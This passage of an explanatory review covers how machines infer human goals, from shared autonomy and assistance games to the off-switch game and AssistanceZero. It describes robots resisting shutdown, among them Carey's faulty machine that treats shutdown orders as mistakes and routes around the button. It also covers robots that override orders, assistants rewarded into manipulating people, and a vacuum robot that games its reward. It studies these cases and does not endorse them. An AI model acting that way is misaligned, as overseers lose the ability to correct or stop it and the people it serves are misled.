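value of asking = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The machine should therefore skip the question only if p is above about 0.967. After the person takes two steps right in the corridor, a machine that ignores false beliefs estimates p at 0.982. A machine that allows for a 20% chance that the person wrongly believes the drinks are in each other's places estimates it at 0.789.

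| The machine | p | Fetch coffee | Ask | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignores false beliefs | 0.982 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| allows for them | 0.789 | −0.27 | 0.80 | 0 |

The machine that ignores false beliefs fetches the coffee and calculates an expected gain of 0.89. If one person in five has the drinks mixed up, it actually loses 0.27 per trip on average. Its flawed model of behaviour leads it to the wrong answer and also keeps it from asking the question that would have corrected it.

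Watching for longer is sometimes an easier way to find out what the person wants. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants in a block-building grid, notes that a late guess leaves little time to help, while an early wrong one can waste a lot of effort because the assistant works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course. In the corridor example, waiting doesn't help, because the correct probability that the person wants coffee never rises above 0.8, and at 0.8 the expected value of fetching it is still −0.2.

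### Helping by degrees

A device that shares control with its user can also help a little. BRACE, the cursor-steering system from *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, mixes the user's input h with the movement w that an expert program would make:

a = (1 − γ)h + γw.

The number γ runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the program does. Under the paper's assumptions, the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings leave less room for error.

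BRACE sets γ from the probabilities of all the goals instead of picking the most likely goal first. Suppose a user with limited movement is reaching for either a small pill bottle, where the best γ would be 0.8, or a large glass, where it would be 0.2. The device gives the bottle a probability of 60%, and the loss is the squared difference between γ and its best value. If the device assumes the user wants the bottle and sets γ to 0.8, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. If it sets γ to the weighted average, 0.56, the expected loss is 0.086.

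The BRACE paper reports 6.3% higher success rates and 41% more efficient paths than the best earlier methods. When the goal was very uncertain, BRACE did 23% better on completion time than systems that infer the goal and choose the amount of help in separate stages. But BRACE divides its probabilities among a fixed set of targets, so it may pull a user who wants something else towards an object on its list.

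### A game with one shared reward

The methods described so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a poor model of someone teaching a robot. For example, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show the robot where the spare beans are. They also point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the person's reward as its own, because it should help the person get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

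They define what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and at every step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values and learns from what the person does. Because the two share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without any extra incentive for either.

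In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If the person were working alone, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the person does better by not acting as if alone, even when the robot expects them to.

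Finding the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the task can be reduced to a single planning problem with a hidden state, in which the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, exact solutions remained infeasible for most practical tasks.

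### Treating actions as signals

A robot that ignores a person's attempts to teach it can leave that person unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. The person wants either a low shape, which needs the next block at the side, or a tall one, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

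Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25%. The person puts a block at the side. A perfectly sensible person would do this every time for the low shape and half the time for the tall one, so the probability of the low shape rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put one at the side and completed the same wrong structure. This happens whenever the low shape's initial probability is below one third. A higher β can't prevent this error because the calculation already assumes a perfectly sensible person.

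Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that assumes people choose actions partly to inform it. If someone puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that they want the low shape, because they could have made clear that they wanted the tall one by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal after one action, which also makes the best strategy easy to compute.

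But people may not be trying to signal anything to the robot. If half of those who want the tall shape start at the side without thinking about the robot, this robot builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary robot, which always builds the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do than the ordinary one does, however accurate its model of them is. In this example, a person who knows how this robot works can always get the shape they want.

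Some evidence suggests that people signal when they know they are helping somebody. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place keys in a maze so that another player could work out which door each key opened. A model that balanced informative placement against convenience correlated with their choices at 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a model based on convenience alone. This result may not carry over to someone cooking with a robot's help, because the participants' task was to inform another player, while the cook is mostly focused on making dinner.

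### Why a machine might let itself be switched off

Pressing an off switch is also informative. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, who knows it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

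Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

A person who never makes mistakes stops the robot exactly when U is negative. With such a person, Δ is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If we ignore the inconvenience of interrupting, even a confident machine gains a little by waiting. Suppose the corridor machine announces that it is about to fetch coffee. At p = 0.982, acting at once is worth 0.89 and waiting is worth 0.98, because the person would stop the machine in the 1.8% of cases where coffee is wrong.

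But people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever drink they want, a machine that is 98.2% confident in its guess gains by waiting only if e is below about 8%. A machine that is 78.9% confident gains if e is below about 43%. An overconfident machine therefore has a reason to bypass people whose judgement is good enough to improve its decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best when

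σ² · E[π′(U)] > |μ| · Pr(C).

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to permit an action when it is slightly better. The left side is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track U closely. The right side is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Suppose μ is 1 and the person permits an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), with β = 1. If σ is 1, the left side is about 0.18 and the right side about 0.30, so the robot acts without waiting. If σ is 2, the sides are about 0.56 and 0.35, so it waits.

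Bypassing the person can be the right choice. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a hazard. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

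### When the machine's doubts are the wrong ones

The argument for waiting requires the robot's probabilities to be right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine out of ten, a programming error has flipped the sign of the θ term, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, it expects to gain 54 from an action that loses 50. If the person tells it to shut down, it treats the order as a mistake, because it calculates that the risky action is better for either value of θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in only 5% of cases, but these lower the average across all cases by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can add to it.

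*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Carey's example shows that uncertainty isn't enough, since the faulty machine is unsure about θ but certain of the sign.

Programming the machine to obey every shutdown order solves the problem if the machine can't avoid the order. If it can, the faulty machine will take a route where the shutdown button doesn't work. Engineers could try to make it indifferent by rewarding a shutdown exactly as much as carrying on, but then even the slightest advantage in avoiding the button would lead the machine to avoid it. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module, and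 Carey leaves open how to guarantee that.

Total obedience has a drawback too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people sometimes give orders against their own interests, a robot does better on average if it infers their preferences from those orders and acts on the inference than if it always obeys. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that serve the person. The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct.

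In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than those that always obeyed. For example, a robot whose reward function has no feature for broken glass may overrule someone who sends it the long way round to avoid it, but a robot with a needless feature for the colour of the floor only takes longer to learn.

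Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to take the ordered action. If they often wouldn't, something is probably missing from its model, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results for robots with missing features. Carey objects that the trial can't detect every fault. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one will find during the trial that it predicts the person perfectly, and will then take the bad action.

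### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

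A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so building almost nothing was the easiest way to stop losing points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts rewards and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

The researchers tested it with a simulated person, trained to imitate people, on houses that were not in the training data.

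| | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 200 | 70.8% | none |
| Best version of the standard method | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

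The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while it still knows very little about the house. It also learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But a misplaced block lowers the score by one point and is easy to remove, so an assistant has little reason to ask first. Every player also had a fixed plan, while people at home often don't have one.

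### What people can teach by accident or on purpose

A machine that learns from people can learn their bad behaviour, whether careless or deliberate. Evidence is lacking about physical robots trained on video of careless or violent people. The closest evidence comes from the "nasty" driving style in Abbeel and Ng's simulator and the insecure-code experiment of Betley and colleagues, though a language model wrote the examples in the second.

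A machine can also mistake a means for an end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which dumps the dirt so it can clean it up again. A robot that watches a cleaner all day could acquire the same goal, because it sees the cleaner removing dirt but not preventing it. The vacuum robot is a thought experiment. The closest experimental result is goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but that network learned by trial and error rather than from people.

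The standard assistance game has only one person, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing goals as a possible extension. A group makes the computation harder, and behaviour also doesn't show how strong one person's preference is compared with another's. Suppose Ann and Ben share one pot. Her choices fit a preference for tea with a strength of 2, and his fit a preference for coffee with a strength of 1, so adding their preferences together favours tea. But each fitted strength is the real strength multiplied by that person's β, which measures how reliably they choose. If Ann chooses three times as reliably as Ben, his preference is the stronger one. More observation of their choices can't settle this, so somebody has to decide how to weigh their preferences against each other.

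An assistance game also has no test of whether the person's aim is acceptable. The robot's reward is the person's reward, even if the person is a burglar. A robot that infers goals well would then help the burglar more effectively, and it might be less likely to stop if anyone else told it to. Designers could add limits, but they would have to base them on something other than the inferred goal.

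Inferred goals can also be used to steer a person. The usual definition of the game treats θ as fixed, so it can't represent a machine that changes what people want. If designers instead rewarded a machine for satisfying whatever the person wants by the end of the day, it could score well by talking a tea drinker into coffee when there is no tea. Laidlaw and colleagues cite research showing that training on human approval can reward deceptive or manipulative assistants, because people sometimes approve of unhelpful actions. That research concerns approval as a training signal, not goal inference. Zhi-Xuan, quoted by MIT CSAIL, says that algorithms exploiting unplanned use of social media have led people towards "dependency and polarization", and hopes that future systems will recognise bad habits instead of reinforcing them. This is an opinion about existing products, which the accompanying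 study didn't test.

### Are robots directing their own learning?

In April 2026, an NPR story brought some of these worries to the public. The radio version, *Self-aware robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (The Public's Radio), discussed how risky it is to let robots direct their own learning, and what would stop someone from teaching one to hurt people. Susan Schneider, who studies AI at Florida Atlantic University, said the work would alarm any AI safety researcher. In the written version, *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (NHPR, 2026), she added that people could turn later versions into weapons. Robert Platt, a roboticist at Northeastern University, called the work a breakthrough and possibly a turning point. Sthithpragya Gupta, one of the robots' developers, wants rules soon on who may operate a robot and how.

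The experiment gives little support to the idea of robots in charge of their own learning, because the researchers chose the task and the demonstrations, and the robots adjusted only how they moved. According to EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026), the researchers used motion capture to record a person pushing a block off a conveyor belt, placing it on a table and throwing it into a basket. They turned the recordings into general movement strategies, which software fitted to three commercial robots with different joints.

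Schneider's concern about misuse doesn't depend on robots teaching themselves. NHPR reports that the researchers included protocols to keep the robots from hurting people. EPFL describes safety as keeping each arm within its mechanical limits, but an arm can throw a block at a person without exceeding them. The concern about self-directed learning applies better to robots that practise after watching. In the work of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, for example, a learned model determines what counts as success, although people chose the tasks there too.

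### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a machine that knew exactly what someone preferred might pursue the wrong goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor summary of human values. A list of preferences records that someone chose coffee, but not whether they value it as a pleasure, a habit or a courtesy to the host. A single reward function also assumes that people can always trade one value against another, such as loyalty against money, which may not be true of everyone. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable.

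They propose that machines should follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A robot that packs eggs for a café would have to meet standards for packers, such as labelling honestly and not shipping cracked eggs, even if the café's owner would prefer otherwise. This deals with the burglar more directly than an assistance game does, and it gives Ann and Ben something to agree on other than the strength of their preferences.

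Mathematically, θ in an assistance game can stand for anything a person cares about, including fairness and the law, but a robot that watches one person learns about the law only as far as that person respects it. The alternative, negotiated standards, can be unjust if some of the people affected have no say. No standard for packers specifies which carton this café wants for its brown eggs, so the robot would still have to infer that from what people do, or ask.
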